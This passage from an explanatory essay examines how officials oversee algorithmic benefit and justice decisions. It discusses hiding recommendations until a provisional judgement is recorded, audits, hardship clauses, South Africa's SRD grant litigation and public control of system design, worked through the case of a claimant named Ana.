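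Green may be too pessimistic about officials. He judges them mostly by how well they predict, and an override can be right for other reasons, as when Virginia's judges were lenient with young offenders. The screeners in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County also did better than his account suggests. But results that vary this much are a good reason to test oversight in each office before relying on it.

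### Testing the official and the software together

Green would make an agency justify a system in writing before using it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
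|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

Ana's claim probably belongs in the bottom right corner. The model is accurate about groups of claimants, but deciding whether to withhold her rent money requires judgement about her circumstances. On Green's view, the department would have to show that its officials make better decisions with the model than without it.

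He suggests experiments with members of the public first, then with officials. Ana's department could write 200 practice files and give 20 of them an innocent explanation that an official can discover only by phoning. Half the officials would see the software's recommendations. If they made fewer calls and missed more of the explanations than the other half, the system would fail the test, however accurate its scores were.

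Officials who know they are being tested may phone more often than they would with a real backlog, so the agency would have to keep checking after launch. The agency would also be reporting on software it already wants to use. The gaps in the American inventory suggest that requiring reports will not achieve much unless someone can stop a system that has no report.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

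One of the easiest remedies is to hide the algorithm's recommendation until the official has recorded a provisional decision. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help, and he calls the approach promising but in need of more study.

Recording officials' judgements before they see the software's advice would also show the office how much the software influences them. Suppose an official handles 100 files, and his initial judgement differs from the software's advice on 20. After seeing the advice, he changes his mind on 15 of those. An ordinary record would show only that he accepted 95 recommendations, much like the figure for Spain's VioGén. Recording his initial judgements would show that he reached the same conclusion independently in 80 cases and changed his mind in 15. The office can reinvestigate those 15. If the software was right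 about 12 of them, he was sensible to listen, but if it was right about only three, he is deferring too much.

Asking the official to decide before he sees the software's judgement makes no difference if he has only the form to go on. He would look at Ana's new account and two moves, write "withhold" and then find that the software agrees. He could take this for confirmation, although both judgements came from the same few facts. If he is in a hurry, he may also type anything to unlock the next screen.

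### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. This is understandable, since most of the bail judges' overrides turned out to be poor. But the rule makes accepting the system's recommendation easier than overriding it, as the calculation for Ana's official showed.

Officials who must give reasons only when they reject an AI system's suggestion have an incentive to accept it. The office can remove that incentive by asking for reasons for accepting it too. A 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues offers some indirect support, because people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work. But nobody in it had to justify accepting a suggestion, so it doesn't show whether that requirement would have made them more careful.

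Officials' written reasons are likely to become boilerplate. "High risk score and new bank account" would fit thousands of files, and a language model can produce a more polished version in a second. The office could require the official to state one fact they checked and how they checked it. A supervisor could then take ten sets of reasons, remove the names and see whether a colleague can match them to the right files.

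Reasons also take time. At two minutes each, 100 of them would use up 200 minutes, or almost half of a seven-hour day.

### Time, new facts and software that can only approve

An official who has to close 100 cases in seven hours has 4.2 minutes for each. If he spent 15 minutes on the phone with each person, he would get through 28. Even with more time, he could study Ana's form for an hour without learning about her partner. He also needs a working phone number, permission to ask for documents, and a manager who doesn't judge him only by the number of files he closes.

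The office can find some of this time by letting the software approve claims but never refuse them. In the earlier example, the model scored 9,000 of 10,000 claims at 5%. Staff would need 700 hours to spend 4.2 minutes on every claim. If the software pays the 9,000 automatically, they can use those hours to spend 42 minutes on each of the remaining 1,000. However, the office also pays the 450 fraudulent claims among the 9,000, some of which an official might have caught. Britain's tool for Universal Credit advances seems to work roughly this way.

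This arrangement suits payments that the state can afford to get wrong or can recover later. It would be reckless to let software release people from jail because it classified them as harmless. In child protection cases, neither answer is safe enough to automate.

Even for payments, a claimant may lose her flat while her file waits three weeks for an official, although no one has refused her. The official also knows that the software did not approve any of the files he sees. In this example 41% of them are fraudulent, so he may start to suspect every claimant. The British department's practice of mixing in randomly chosen requests should help, because some files then reach him by chance.

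### Auditing more than the overrides

Green wants agencies to record overrides and check, for example, whether officials depart from the advice more often for one racial group. But he objects to treating a high number of overrides as proof of good oversight. An official required to override 10% of decisions could do so by reversing every tenth one, regardless of its merits. Still, European and British regulators warn in their guidance that if a person nearly always agrees with the system, the system's decisions may count as solely automated.

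An audit should include decisions in which the official followed the AI's recommendation. Suppose officials accept 1,000 recommendations and override 50. Auditors reinvestigate all the overrides and find 20 mistakes. They then reinvestigate 50 of the accepted recommendations, chosen at random, and find five mistakes, which suggests about 100 among the 1,000. A manager who looked only at overrides would see a 40% error rate and tell staff to stop overriding, without learning that the accepted recommendations probably included more mistakes in total.

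Reinvestigation is expensive, and it can't show whether someone a judge jailed would have returned to court. Officials may also start avoiding unusual decisions if they expect to get into trouble for them, as Judge Li might when the court's software flags her sentence.

If a system leaves out something the decision requires, Green would rather change the system or stop using it than rely on officials to supply what is missing. That is good advice when the same fact is missing from thousands of files, but it is less helpful for rare facts, because no form can list them all and an official working without software would have the same form.

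### Hardship clauses

These remedies may help an official discover why a case is unusual, but he also needs the legal power to act on what he finds. A hardship clause lets him depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. The Dutch benefits law of 2005 had no workable hardship clause, and lawmakers added one after the childcare scandal. An official with that power could compare Nadia's missing €400 with her €9,600 debt and reduce what she owes.

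A hardship clause helps only if officials are willing to use it. The Dutch managers who chose the harsher reading of the old law could have read such a clause so narrowly that nobody qualified.

Officials will also disagree about what counts as hardship. The department can reduce this disagreement by publishing anonymous summaries of its decisions that later claimants can cite. If the summaries show hundreds of parents with small gaps in their records, parliament should change the repayment rule, since most people won't know they can ask for an exception.

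### An appeal that could not hear anything new

In South Africa, people who were automatically refused the Social Relief of Distress grant could appeal, but they could not explain what was wrong with the refusal. The grant began in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic and now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with very little income. Since April 2022, the rules have required people to apply online.

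Twala (2025), the High Court judge who later ruled on the scheme, describes two automated checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. One looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other checks how much money went into the applicant's bank account that month. If the total was more than R624, the applicant doesn't get the grant. If the two checks conflict, the bank's figure takes precedence.

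Suppose Lindiwe has no income, but her brother sends her R800 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check shows the amount but not the purpose, so she loses the grant. Loans can cause the same problem, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

Lindiwe could appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days. But a regulation barred her from submitting evidence she had not given the agency when she applied, and the application form had no place for extra evidence. The tribunal would therefore see the same R800 as the agency did, and nothing about the medicine.

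The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is hard to determine. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, and Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the new digital process. But applications also halved, and the new rules lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 (a court settlement later led to the present R624). In 2021, university researchers estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. The organizations challenging the scheme cited this estimate in court, but it predates the 2022 rules, so the rate may have changed.

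In January 2025 Twala held that the online-only rule, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He also ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the R800 from Lindiwe's brother would not count. The government conceded that the appeal was too narrow but argued that a wider one would correct wrongful refusals. Twala thought applicants would still have to wait too long.

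The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the department's lawyer argued that applicants learn why the agency refused them and can then correct the database, and that the tribunal then checks the information again. This might help a graduate whom the student aid office still lists years later, if the office answers him. It would not help Lindiwe, because her bank record is accurate.

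Jason Brickhill, the organizations' lawyer, told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% of them fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The high failure rate could also mean that most of the refusals were correct. But if the tribunal mostly consults the same sources again, its agreement with the first decision is very weak evidence that the decision was right.

The government's strongest argument against human review is the number of staff it would require. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the department's lawyer said that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because there are about 15 million people on the system. If each official reviewed 100 files a day, 20 days a month, reviewing everyone each month would take 7,500 full-time officials. Reviewing only the million appeals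 would take 500, or nearly 1,800 if each appeal took 15 minutes.

Even 500 officials is a lot for decisions worth R370 each. The agency could prevent many of the appeals by asking what each large deposit was for and checking a sample of the answers. An official who had looked into Lindiwe's deposits once could also leave a note for the following month. The Treasury gave the court much larger figures, R93 billion to R139 billion, but these depend on how far the grant and the income limit rise and are not the cost of human review.

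The court had still not ruled on the SRD grant by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

### Public control of the design

Even with better procedures for officials, people whom claimants never meet still set the threshold, the form and the payment rules. Green's second stage is meant to give the public some control over these choices. An agency would have to publish its justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes.

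This gives voters someone to blame, but councillors with a long technical report and a full agenda may approve whatever the data team recommends. The rules on what the report must explain are therefore important.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, criticizes the two kinds of explanation most often proposed. One is the counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what would have changed the result. Ana's letter might say that she would have received the money if her bank account had been open for 60 days. That could help her next time, but it treats the account as her mistake and gives her no way to ask why new accounts count against her. Pamuk worries more about parents who might have to quit alcohol or move house to keep a child, on the advice of a system whose reasoning they can't examine. The explanation would show them how to keep the child, but it would also give the state more power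 over how they live.

The other kind is technical disclosure. Publishing a model's inputs and parameters mainly helps people who can interpret them, many of whom work for the companies that build such systems.

Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole to citizens, including its aims, how well it meets them and who gains or loses. For people with Ana's profile, the minister would have to say something like: "We stop payments to 700 honest people in order to stop 300 fraudsters, and we think this is worth it because…" Voters could argue about that without knowing any statistics. Pamuk doesn't expect them all to accept the minister's reasons, but they would know what to object to. Officials could justify the system well without examining Ana's own case, so she would also need a review.

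The principle of "meaningful public control" comes from the debate about criminal sentencing. On this view, a sentence expresses the community's condemnation of a crime, so someone entitled to act for the community must be responsible for it. A judge who always copies the software's answer is not responsible in this sense, even if the software is as good at sentencing as he is. Public employees who design the software can be responsible instead. If they make it recommend harsher sentences for burgling a home than for burgling a shop, they have made that judgement for the community. A company could design the software only if its instructions were strict enough to leave such choices to public employees. Machine learning makes this kind of control difficult, because nobody chooses a model's individual weights.

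The principle applies less directly to benefits, since refusing a payment doesn't usually condemn anyone. But the department comes fairly close to condemning Ana when it sends her a letter saying it suspects her of fraud.

### Ana's claim under a better procedure

Suppose Ana's department adopts all of these remedies. She applies, and the model gives her claim a score of 30%. The software may pay claims that score below 25%, but it can't refuse a claim or withhold payment, so her file goes to an official.

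He sees the form without the score. The new account and the two moves look suspicious, so he records "withhold" as his provisional decision. Because he chose "withhold", he must contact her before he does anything else.

The procedure could go badly wrong here, because the number on Ana's form belongs to a phone that her partner pays for and may still have. The form therefore needs to ask for a safe way to reach her. Ana has given the shelter's number for this, and she calls back on Tuesday, explains why she moved and sends a photograph of the shelter's letter.

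The official changes his decision to "pay". The screen shows the score and the recommendation to withhold only after he has done this. He keeps his decision and writes two sentences about the letter and the call, no more than he would have had to write if he had agreed with the software. The department normally waits until a bank account is 14 days old before paying into it, but he uses the hardship clause to waive the wait, so Ana can pay her rent on Wednesday.

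She has waited about two days. Under the old procedure, the official could have clicked "accept" within minutes, and she would have waited weeks for a tribunal.

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the software holds back 1,000 and adds 50 low-scoring ones at random, so 50 people who would have been paid at once have to wait. If each file takes ten minutes and 700 of them also need a 15-minute call, officials spend 350 hours, half the time they would need to look at all 10,000 files for 4.2 minutes each. But if the department already let software approve the easy claims and spent 4.2 minutes on each of the other 1,050, it was using only 73.5 hours, so it would need about two more full-time officials for a month's claims.

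Some people will not answer the department's calls. After two days, the department could pay them a week's rent and keep calling. This would protect someone who is in hospital, but some fraudsters would learn to ignore the calls.

The new procedure is also less consistent than the software. Another official calls a woman who tells the same story but has no letter. He doesn't believe her and withholds the money. Both officials followed every step, but one of them probably made a serious mistake. Because both wrote down their reasons, an auditor can compare the two files and ask the department whether it intends to require a letter.

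The department might respond by adding a box to the form for people to tick if they have left a violent home. The outcome for women like Ana would then no longer depend on which official opened the file. Some fraudsters would tick the box too, so the minister would have to decide how much proof to ask for.
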